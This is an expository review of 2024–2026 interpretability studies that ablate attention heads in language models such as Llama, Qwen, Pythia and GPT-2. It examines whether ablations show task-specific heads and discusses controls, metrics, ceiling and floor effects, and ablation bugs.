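### Finding heads by ablating random groups

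The obvious way to screen a model is to ablate each head in turn. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 1,024 benchmark runs. Finding a set of five heads takes 5,120 runs if each search ablates the most damaging head before the next search begins. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablate many heads at once, aiming for a similar result with a few hundred runs.

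In each run, they zero-ablate a random selection of heads and record the model's accuracy. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, they used 100 runs on 100 problems, with about 2% of the heads off in each run. They balanced the selections so that every head was off about equally often, which here means in about two runs. They then fitted the equation

yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ + error

where yᵢ is the accuracy in run i and β₀ is the accuracy with nothing ablated. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy from ablating head j.

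With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 equations, countless solutions fit equally well. Lasso regression chooses among them by minimising

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the total size of the effects. The penalty makes most of the xⱼ exactly zero, so the solution explains the results with only a few heads. Bair and colleagues keep the five heads with the most negative xⱼ.

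The method assumes that few heads matter for the task and that their effects roughly add up. The second assumption fails for two heads that back each other up. If each head is off in 2% of 100 runs, a given pair has only about a 4% chance of ever being off together, so the method will usually miss both heads.

Using few runs also makes the ranking noisy. Bair and colleagues compared it with the ranking from ablating every head once. On average, 100 runs recovered half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, while 300 runs recovered two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. Ablating only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowers accuracy on GSM8K by about 35 points, which is most of the effect of ablating all five heads. An earlier study of arithmetic had already identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation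 and the other to the second. This independent evidence makes a role in arithmetic more credible for these two heads than for the other three.

The method also saves fewer runs than it appears to. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with each of three proportions of ablated heads, then keeping the setting that finds the most damaging heads. Starting afresh for each setting would take 1,800 runs, more than ablating every head once.

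### What the maths heads spare

They ran the screen on six models and four abilities: maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming. As off-target tasks, they used the average of four general benchmarks, which test knowledge, reading and common sense. The table gives the change in percentage points after ablating the five heads found for each ability in two of the models:

| Heads ablated | Llama-3.1-8B, own task | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen-2.5-7B, own task | Qwen-2.5-7B, general |
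|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Code | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

The maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B clearly matter more than randomly chosen ones. Zero ablation of the maths heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by nearly as much (36.3 points), while ablating five random heads lowered it by 6.0 points. The swearing results rest on only 12 prompts and varied widely between repetitions in most of the models.

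Each row is a single dissociation, so one shared resource could still explain it. Solving a GSM8K problem means writing out several steps of reasoning, where one mistake can make the answer wrong, while the general benchmarks only require the model to prefer the right option. Heads that help the model write long, coherent text would therefore look like maths heads.

For maths, another result makes this unlikely. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a set of plain arithmetic questions, which Bair and colleagues scored in the same way as the general benchmarks. Ablating the heads found with the arithmetic questions lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. The damage to maths therefore appears in both formats. There is no such check across formats for the other abilities. Ablating the coding heads also lowered the score on a second coding benchmark by 15.9 points,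 but both coding benchmarks require the model to write programs.

Comparing the maths heads with the coding heads would be a better test, because GSM8K and the coding tasks both require long answers. However, in the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, the cells for maths heads on coding tasks and coding heads on maths tasks are blank, so we can't tell from those results whether each set of heads affects its own tasks more than the other set's tasks.

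### Heads that every screen finds

In some models, Bair and colleagues found the same few heads for several abilities, and they call these universal heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the universal head that did the most damage when ablated was head 29 in layer 1, which resembles the imaginary all-purpose head J. Ablating it alone lowered the GSM8K score by 77.3 points, more than ablating all five maths heads, and the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one coding benchmark, the model answered every question with a function that tests whether a number is prime. Scores on the general benchmarks fell by 37.9 points on average.

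A researcher who measured only GSM8K would have called this the model's most important maths head. Bair and colleagues avoided that mistake by excluding universal heads from the task-specific sets, so the small losses on general benchmarks are partly a result of the selection. These losses are evidence that many of the remaining heads are specific, but not that screening for damage alone would find only specific heads.

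"Universal" is also too broad a name, because ablating the same head left swearing and rhyming almost unchanged (−0.25 and +0.8 points). The answers in these tasks are single words or short lists, so the head may matter mainly for longer answers and for choosing between options.

The choice of off-target tasks can also change the role a head appears to have. Bair and colleagues screened for heads that matter on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy on WMDP to about the level of guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the same level. Without the MMLU result, the head would have seemed specific to hazardous knowledge. Scores on three other benchmarks barely changed, so Bair and colleagues suggest that the head serves knowledge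 questions in a particular multiple-choice format.

### Heads chosen by where they attend

Many claims about a head's role start from its attention pattern rather than from a screen for damage. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this approach on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the same three models used in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*.

In the first task, the model must name the person who receives an object, as in the John and Mary example. In the second, it must complete an end year that comes after the start year, so "from the year 1732 to the year 17" needs a number above 32. In the third, it must continue an ordered list, such as days of the week. In the last, it is told where two people live and must name one person's city.

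For each task, Xu chose the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the prompt to the position that a proposed mechanism would read. The names task has two sets, because an earlier study of GPT-2 had proposed one kind of head that attends to the right name and copies it, and another that attends to the wrong name and suppresses it. Xu then mean-ablated each set. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change after ablating five random heads from the same layers in brackets:

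| Task and heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, heads attending to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Names, heads attending to the wrong name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Later year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Next item | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Person's city | +37 (−7.6) | −27 (+6.0) | −9 (about −6) |

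The bracketed figures in the first four rows are averages of ten random draws, while Xu gives a single figure without a spread for the last row. In four of the 15 cells, ablating the chosen heads did less harm than ablating random ones. One of these cells includes a Pythia head that attends about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one, the strongest attention pattern of its kind in the three models. Ablating it together with four similar heads improved accuracy by 7 points.

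Xu concludes that the Pythia heads attend to a name the model has already identified in earlier layers, but these heads still contribute, at least when the heads that attend to the wrong name are missing. Ablating both sets lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for ablating only the heads that attend to the wrong name, and made the model favor the wrong name. Ablating only the heads that attend to the right name does not reveal their contribution.

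Accuracy also does not show some effects. In OLMo, ablating the heads for the later-year task barely changed accuracy from 99.6%, but lowered the logit difference by 1.98 from about 5. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the wrong name lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy stayed the same. Both sets of heads therefore contribute to their tasks.

The most surprising result was on the city task in Pythia, where ablating the five chosen heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Ablating any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, so each interfered with the task on its own. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, regardless of its content, and only secondarily to the correct city. When Xu excluded heads of this kind and chose again, ablating the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo, however, ablating the original set lowered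 accuracy by 27 points, while ablating the set chosen after this exclusion lowered it by only 0.8. Attention to the first token is therefore not a reliable sign that a head has no role in the task.

Xu also ablated previous-token heads on every task, which gives one row of the dissociation matrix. In Pythia, accuracy fell by 82 points on names, 28 on the next item and 6 on cities, but did not change on years. In OLMoE, it fell by 58 points on the next item, 38 on cities and 6 on years, but rose by 26 on names. The same kind of head can be essential for a task in one model and interfere with it in another, so a result from one model is weak evidence about a head's role in other models.

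The name "previous-token head" may still be right, but it can't be used to predict which tasks ablation will harm. To find a double dissociation, Xu would also have had to ablate each task-specific set of heads and test the model on the other tasks. For example, ablating the Pythia heads for the later-year task might harm performance on the names task as well.

Xu draws two broader conclusions that both go somewhat beyond the evidence. One is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model depend mainly on the same kind of head to a similar degree. But on the city task, intervening on previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, and the effects were similar in size (32 and 38 points).

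The other is a hypothesis that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, rely on previous-token heads to solve most tasks. It is based on three tasks in OLMoE, the only such model Xu tested. The next-item and city tasks are better evidence for it than the later-year task. On the later-year task, ablating previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points and ablating the task's own heads lowered it by 4.6, a difference of seven prompts out of 500. Measured by logit difference, ablating the task's own heads had the larger effect. The comparison also ablated eight previous-token heads but only five of the task's own. Xu proposes testing the hypothesis on other mixture-of-experts models.

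### Two language disorders from overlapping heads

Neuropsychologists have long used aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to argue that different parts of the brain do different things. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that make language models produce either pattern.

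The experiment asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and, separately, to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers estimated the probability that each answer was Broca-like, Wernicke-like, healthy or one of two other types, including mechanical nonsense. The search ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the answer then resembled the target type. It added heads to the ablated set in that order until the target's probability passed 50%, then restored any head whose ablation wasn't necessary for that result.

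In 13 combinations of model and request, the search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion. The two lesions shared 517 heads across these 13 pairs, about three times as many as expected by chance, and the overlap was statistically significant in 11 pairs. In the median pair, the shared heads made up 54% of the smaller lesion. Different symptoms can therefore come from overlapping sets of heads.

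The two lesions also satisfy the inequalities of a double dissociation, but the search guarantees this. The two probabilities add up to one, so an answer that is more than 50% likely to be Wernicke-like is less than 50% likely to be Broca-like. Each lesion must therefore produce more of its own type of answer than the other lesion does. Finding two such lesions shows that both types of answer are possible, but the double dissociation pattern adds no evidence that the model has two language functions.

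A fair test is whether the lesions produce the same type of speech on new prompts. Only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts matched the targeted type. The lesions still damaged language in general, lowering the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4. The search seems to have found general damage that happened to look Broca-like or Wernicke-like on one prompt.

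General damage would also explain much of the overlap. Across heads, the effects of ablation on the Broca and Wernicke probabilities had a median rank correlation of 0.93. When ablating a head makes the text look less healthy, it frees probability for all the other types, so both probabilities can rise together. The search then built both lesions from nearly the same ranking of heads, which makes the overlap poor evidence for a shared language mechanism.

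Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared lesions in much larger parts of a model and found that the location of a lesion does affect the symptoms. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or feed-forward matrix at a time, in five models with about one billion parameters. Another language model then checked the answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or repeated phrases.

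The two kinds of lesion did almost the same amount of harm, with at least one symptom appearing in 56.8% of answers after damage to attention and 59.4% after damage to feed-forward blocks. But feed-forward damage led to more unclear, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. Early lesions caused more problems with grammar and meaning, and late-middle lesions caused more problems with fluency.

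Roll and colleagues found a Euclidean distance of 3.73 percentage points between the symptom rates in the two mixes, or 8.05 when they zeroed the whole matrix. The difference remained when they compared lesions with a similar total number of symptoms, so it doesn't come only from one kind of lesion causing more symptoms. It is small, however, and the largest shift they list for any symptom is 2.2 points.

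These results are compatible with the overlapping heads. Attention and feed-forward blocks do different things, so damaging them could easily have different effects even if heads within the attention layers have overlapping roles. Zeroing a whole attention matrix affects every head in the layer at once, so it can't separate one head's role from another's.

### Scoring a head against its worst off-target task

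Bair and colleagues averaged the damage over several off-target tasks. An average of 1 point over four benchmarks could be a loss of 1 point on each or of 4 points on one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses a stricter score that depends on the worst case:

selectivity of head h = (damage to the target task) − (largest damage to any other task)

Damage here is the drop in the correct answer's log-probability, in nats, after zero-ablating the head. Ablating a highly selective head damages its target task more than any other task compared.

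Quirke applied this to 7–8 billion parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. There were six groups of questions, with 25 questions in each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, clock times, and facts as a control. For each model and group, Quirke ablated the five heads with the highest selectivity together. Of the 18 sets, Quirke judged 13 cleanly selective, two selective but with wider damage, and three not selective. These are six of them:

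| Model and target | Target damage | Largest off-target damage | Selectivity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | Clean |
| Llama, number properties | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | Clean |
| Llama, comparison | 0.611 | 0.098 | 0.513 | Clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | Clean |
| Mistral, number properties | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | Broad |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | Not selective |

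The Mistral arithmetic heads show why the off-target tasks matter. The damage to arithmetic from intervening on these heads is among the largest in the screen, but performance on another group of questions falls just as much.

The meaning of "clean" is less clear. Ablating Llama's date heads lowers another group by 0.721 nats, three times the off-target damage of the Mistral set that Quirke calls broad. The score also compares damage across tasks, so the scale problem applies here too.

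The same figures can support a comparison that avoids this problem, between the effects of different ablations on the same group. Ablating Llama's heads for number properties lowers performance on that group by 0.545 nats and on any other group by at most 0.014. Ablating the comparison heads lowers performance on comparison by 0.611 nats and on any other group by at most 0.098. Ablating each set therefore damages its own group more than ablating the other set does, so the two sets show a double dissociation. By the same reasoning, at least nine of the 15 possible pairs of sets show one in Llama, at least ten in Mistral and at least two in Qwen.

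This is some of the broadest evidence for crossed effects in language models, but Quirke chose the heads because they damaged one group more than the others. Picking five heads out of a thousand by their scores on 25 questions also favours heads that scored well by luck. A crossed pattern on new questions would be much stronger evidence.

A follow-up by Quirke suggests the concern is real. Quirke tested Qwen's arithmetic heads, which had previously passed as selective, on 120 arithmetic questions and counted exact answers. Ablating the heads eliminated 9.2% of the answers in arithmetic and up to 10.0% in the off-target groups, mostly on clock times. The heads were no longer selective for arithmetic, although it's unclear whether the new questions or the new readout made the difference. Llama's heads for number properties were more selective, with losses of 7.5% on the target and at most 2.5%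 elsewhere.

### Repairing the damage in the same prompt

Quirke tested when a head affects the output, which selectivity doesn't show. The test ablated heads at every position, then restored their original outputs either while the model read the prompt or while it produced the answer. The recovery fraction is the share of the damage from ablation that the restoration removes.

For the most selective arithmetic head in Qwen, restoring the prompt positions repaired 2% of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired all of it, so this head contributes when the model produces the answer. For head 0 in layer 0, the most selective for clock times, restoring the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired 6%.

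Heads in the same set can matter at different points. Among Llama's five heads for number properties, two mattered at the answer, one at the prompt, and another was mixed. The set is selective as a whole, but its heads probably don't all do the same thing, so a name for the set wouldn't describe each head well.

Restoring a head's full output also can't show what information the head carries, because it repairs the damage whether the model needed the instruction to add, the numbers to add, or a constant background signal.

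### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A more demanding test is to insert the head's output from one prompt into another that asks for a different computation. If the head carries the instruction to add, inserting its output from an addition prompt should make the model add when asked to subtract.

Qwen's head for clock times seemed a good candidate because ablating it did selective damage, a simple classifier could read task information from the outputs of its set, and restoring its output at the prompt repaired most of the damage. Quirke took the head's output from prompts such as "What time is it two hours after three o'clock?" and inserted it into matching prompts that asked for the time two hours before. The correct answers in this example are five and one, respectively.

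When Quirke inserted the head's output from an addition prompt into a prompt for a different operation, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable. As a control, Quirke inserted the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the receiving prompt in a different form. This raised the same log-probability by 1.338 nats, making the answer about 3.8 times as probable. The control involved no change of operation, so the rise in the first test doesn't show that the head carries the operation. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely.

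Quirke concludes that the head carries broad information about the prompt. This fits its position in the first layer, where it reads only token embeddings and so can't have done the calculation. At most, it could pass on a word such as "after" that determines what later layers do.

Other heads failed the test because inserting their outputs had little effect. Quirke tried eight heads and sets of heads whose damage could mostly be repaired at the prompt. Inserting the output of Llama's prompt-reading head for number properties changed the log-probability of the other prompt's answer by only 0.001 nats. Two of Llama's comparison heads moved it slightly in the wrong direction (−0.21 and −0.02), and Mistral's date heads had almost no effect. Mistral's comparison heads did have an effect, but the controls again moved the answers about as much.

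The attempt that came closest to succeeding used part of the output of a Qwen head that Quirke had found separately. This part carried information about order, such as largest and smallest. Adding it in a later layer raised the log-probability of the other answer by 0.222 nats but didn't change the model's choice, even on questions where the choice had been close.

This test bears only on claims that a head carries a reusable instruction, as function-vector heads seem to. Failing it does not rule out other roles. For example, a head that copies the second number of a sum to the last position would fail because its output contains a number, not an operation. It would still have that copying role, and the role would be specific to arithmetic if no other task needed it.

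### Whether the test could have succeeded

A negative result means little if the method can't detect a real transfer, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, Quirke computed a function vector from examples of a comparison task and inserted it into Qwen on prompts that contained no instruction. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%, so the method can supply a missing instruction.

When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector never changed the answer to the one it represented. The tests on heads also used prompts that already specified a computation. Since a vector known to carry a task failed under those conditions, a head that carries an operation might fail too.

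The other control used a small transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form. Inserting this signal made the model perform the other operation on 94% of trials, compared with 33% for the best random signal, so overriding an instruction is possible in principle. The other two runs didn't form such a signal and so couldn't test the method. The signal in the successful run was in the residual stream, not the output of a single head.

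The null results, such as those for Mistral's date heads, are therefore inconclusive. The clock-time result is stronger because the inserted output did change the model's answers. The control changed them just as much, so insensitivity can't explain the lack of difference between the two.

Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction in longer problems of the form (a ± b) × c. Adding it never produced the answer to the other operation in 32 attempts each way, though the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. In one of the two cases, the intervention hardly affected the output at all, so that result is weaker than it appears.

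The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, although these included all three models and all five kinds of computation. The head results also lack confidence intervals for each combination, so the small difference between 1.209 and 1.338 shouldn't count as evidence that the control had the larger effect. But a control effect of about the same size is enough to argue against a transfer of addition.

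## Controls, metrics and errors that create or hide specificity

Without a control, Quirke's clock-time head would have seemed to carry the instruction to add. In ablation experiments, too, a coding mistake, a score with no room to fall or a poor comparison can make a head look specific when it isn't, or hide real specificity. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined several of these problems in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

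The target task is copying. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "river stone music paper. river stone music". The model should continue with "paper". The off-target task is adding two numbers from 1 to 20, in the form "Q: 7+12=". Huang used 200 prompts for each task and zero ablation throughout.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang was auditing code for switching off one head at a time. The code set a slice of an attention layer's finished output to zero. In GPT-2 small, this output has 768 numbers and the layer has 12 heads. Just before the output projection, the heads' averaged value vectors lie end to end, so the first 64 numbers belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. It is natural to assume that the layer's output is divided the same way, but the projection lets every head write to all 768 places.

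A toy layer shows what goes wrong. Suppose it has two heads, which compute the single numbers 2 and 3, and an output of two numbers. The projection multiplies the first head's number by (1, 4) and the second head's by (5, 1):

output = 2 × (1, 4) + 3 × (5, 1) = (2, 8) + (15, 3) = (17, 11)

Correctly removing the first head leaves (15, 3). Zeroing the first output number instead leaves (0, 11), which keeps most of what the first head wrote and deletes most of what the second head wrote. The program raises no error because the vector has the same length before and after the projection.

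Huang measured the damage to copying from each of the 144 heads with both methods. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share no top-five heads about 84% of the time, so the faulty method seems to have measured almost nothing about individual heads. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

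A researcher with this bug could fill in a whole dissociation matrix in which no row corresponds to a head. Huang's code has automatic tests that confirm that the ablation changes only the chosen head's slice before the projection and that undoing it restores the original output exactly. Another check is to subtract the head's own term, W_O r, from the layer's finished output, which should give the same logits as the ablation.

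### Scores with no room to fall

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so when accuracy is the metric, any set of heads whose ablation damages copying shows a perfect single dissociation between copying and arithmetic.

Copying accuracy, by contrast, could miss a large loss of confidence. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, and that was nearly always enough to rank the word first.

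Huang therefore used log-probability, which can move in both cases. This solves the problem for copying, but only partly for arithmetic. The correct sum had an average log-probability of −7.44, or about 1 in 1,700. The model couldn't add to begin with, so a further fall can't show that it lost that ability. It might only mean that the model assigns less probability to numbers in general after an equals sign. An off-target task should therefore be one the model can already do.

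Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, report results from larger models that show both limits. They gave Llama-3-8B labelled examples of letter sequences and asked it to label a new one. In one task, half the sequences had a symmetrical centre, like G L O L G, and half were random, so guessing would score 50%. They ablated the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores.

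With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.7%, a loss of 29.7 points. With five, it fell from 58.8% to 49.1%, a loss of 9.7 points. Accuracy fell to about chance in both cases, so the losses differ mainly because the starting accuracies did.

A ceiling effect may explain another of their results. On a task with pairs of words, ablating the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 11.0 points from 83.1% when the prompt had five examples, but by only 3.2 points from 99.4% when it had ten. The heads may matter less when there are more examples, or ablation may have reduced the model's confidence by the same amount but changed fewer answers because its confidence was higher to begin with. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

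A floor effect can also make an ablation look specific when it isn't. Crosbie and Shutova compared prompts with ten examples to prompts with none. On nearly every language task, ablating induction heads in Llama lowered performance more when the prompt had examples, and they take this as evidence that the heads serve in-context learning rather than the model's general functioning. The most striking case was deciding whether a sentence expresses an opinion. Ablating 1% of heads lowered the score by 14.0 points with ten examples and did not lower it without examples. But without examples the intact model scored only 52.6% on a question with two possible answers, so ablation had little room to lower the score.

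Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a fairer test, because the intact model scored 71.1% on it without examples. The losses on this task were 6.8 points with examples and 3.9 without. The difference is in the same direction but far less impressive.

### Choosing heads on one half of the data

Measuring 144 heads and reporting only the top five tends to overstate those heads' effects. Even if every measurement were pure noise, the top five would average about two standard errors above zero.

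To avoid this, Huang split the copying prompts in half before measuring anything, chose the five most damaging heads on one half, and measured them again on the other. The heads ranked almost identically on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck had little to do with the choice. On the new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third. This average comes from ablating each head separately and doesn't measure the effect of ablating all five together.

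Testing on new prompts guards against a chance result, but not against a shortcut that the template allows. In all of these prompts, the correct word is four tokens back from the end, so a head that always attended four tokens back would pass the held-out test without matching any words.

The 0.412 figure should also be compared with a baseline. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from all 144, and another 1,000 sets that matched the chosen heads' layers. Like the chosen set, each matched set had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, but it included none of the chosen heads. The average damage was 0.029 nats for the random sets and 0.051 for the matched ones, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

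The p-value for each comparison is

p = (k + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

where k is the number of control sets that do at least as much damage as the chosen heads. With k = 0, p is about 0.001. Using many sets matters because a single one could land anywhere in a wide range, as Xu's control draws in Pythia did. It also costs nothing here, since Huang had already measured every head and only needed to average different groups of five.

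### Damage to copying or damage in general

The controls show that the five heads matter more for copying than other heads do. To test whether they matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying. The table gives this difference in nats for both models. The arithmetic rows are derived from the published figures by subtraction.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
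|---|---|---|
| Copying, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Arithmetic, chosen heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Arithmetic, random heads | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Contrast, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Contrast, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value of the contrast | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a contrast at least as large as the chosen heads did. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run the contrast shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although the damage to copying stayed well above both controls. Huang concludes that the heads reliably affect copying but that the evidence doesn't support calling the effect specific.

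The contrast subtracts damage in nats on one task from damage in nats on a very different one, so it has the scale problem described earlier. Comparing it with random sets helps only a little, because the random sets do much less damage. In GPT-2 small, the chosen heads did about 14 times as much damage to copying as random heads, and about 15 times as much to arithmetic. If these five heads were simply the most disruptive ones in the model, the random sets' contrast of 0.011 should grow by roughly the same factor, to about 0.16. The actual contrast was 0.139, so the GPT-2 result looked like general damage even before the larger run.

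In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the chosen heads did seven times as much damage to copying as random heads but less than twice as much to arithmetic. None of the 1,000 random sets showed as large a difference between the two tasks. General disruption would have raised both figures together. This is decent evidence of specificity, though DistilGPT2 couldn't do the arithmetic either, and this comparison has no layer-matched control in either model. Huang did the larger run only on GPT-2 small, where it weakened the result.

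Even if the DistilGPT2 result holds up, it doesn't show that these five heads are induction heads. Three of them are in layer 0, and an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Huang doesn't claim they are induction heads, and treats identifying a head's mechanistic role as a further step that needs other evidence.

### Controls from the same layer

Heads in some layers do more damage than others whatever their function, so a control drawn from the whole model can be too lenient. Crosbie and Shutova ran their experiment with both kinds of control. At first they chose random heads from any layer except the last. Later they chose them from the same layers as the induction heads. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, on the task of recognising sequences like X H X H:

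| | Induction heads (3%) | Random heads (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control from almost any layer, zero ablation | −37.0 | −0.1 |
| Control from the same layers, mean ablation | −39.8 | −11.6 |

With the lenient control, the whole loss seems to be due to the choice of induction heads, but the matched control shows that ablating other heads in the same layers causes more than a quarter as much loss. The two experiments also used different kinds of ablation, but this made little difference to the induction-head results, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between the controls. In InternLM2-20B, the other model tested, both controls lowered the score on this task by 4.0 points, so the importance of matching evidently depends on the model.

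Random ablation can also affect one task more than another. When Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 6.0 points on school maths problems but rose by 0.9 on plain arithmetic. Someone who ran this control only on arithmetic would underestimate how much random ablation harms performance on the longer school problems.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used same-layer controls throughout a model's training. They studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word. They compared these distances with people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain.

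In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they picked two heads in layer 3 whose attention to the earlier word ("marinated" or "friendly") grew as the score improved. They set these heads' query and key weights to zero, which makes each head attend equally to every available token. The heads still produce an output, so this tests only where they attend. The controls were the other two heads in the layer, and picking more than two heads would have left too few for a control set that didn't overlap.

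They repeated the comparison at 154 points in training. Ablating the chosen heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than ablating the controls, which is large for a model whose final score was 0.15. The gap first appeared around step 1,000, when the model started to distinguish the meanings.

Early checkpoints are a limited control. Ablating the same heads before they had learned anything made no special difference, but the score was still near its floor, so no ablation could have lowered it much. The later checkpoints are more useful because they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of checkpoint. Ablating one of the two heads did more damage earlier in training and ablating the other did more damage later, which a single test at the end would have missed.

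In a model with 410 million parameters, the corresponding effect was only about 0.001, and in the layer with the best score the chosen heads did not differ from controls. Neither experiment included an off-target task. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads matter only for ambiguous words or would matter equally for unambiguous phrases such as "marinated pork".

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

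An independent researcher looked for the source of a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a direction in the residual stream that becomes active when a word or phrase repeats. Zero-ablating one head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives it, but mean-ablating the same head raised the activity by 7%.

The head could be the source of the feature, or the drop under zero ablation could be an artefact of the zeros. The mean ablation doesn't settle this, because its mean came from the same kind of repetitive prompts as the test and would have left in place any signal that the head writes on all of them. Using a mean taken over ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations.

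Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion is the loss of information the head carried about the input, and only this damage reflects what the head contributed. What they call spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one or unlike any training example.

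One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task. A random replacement that ignores the input can't do less damage on average, because it is a mixture of constants. In GPT-2 small, on prompts like the John and Mary example, the best constant for the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. The extra damage from the other three methods is defined as spoofing.

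However, Li and Janson fit the best constant to one task's prompts, so it can preserve a signal that the head writes on all of them, as the mean may have done in Gemma. The constant would also differ between tasks, so two cells in the same row of a dissociation matrix would come from different interventions.

These large disagreements are for the median component, which may not matter much for the task. For heads that matter a lot, zero and mean ablation often agree, as they did for Bair and colleagues' maths heads. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered the score on the X H X H task by 31.8 points with zero ablation and 31.6 with mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova took their means from general English text, which avoids the problem in Gemma. Mean ablation can also have the larger effect. On one of the word-pair tasks, ablating the top 3% lowered the score by 20.2 points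 with zero ablation and 30.0 with mean ablation.

They also tried a narrower intervention that seems to show spoofing. They left the induction heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In InternLM2-20B, this lowered the score on the X H X H task by 26.9 points, while mean-ablating the same heads lowered it by only 15.6. They infer that the heads depend on this attention pattern. But blocking attention to some tokens shifts it to others, so the heads were probably copying the wrong tokens, which can lower the score more than copying nothing.

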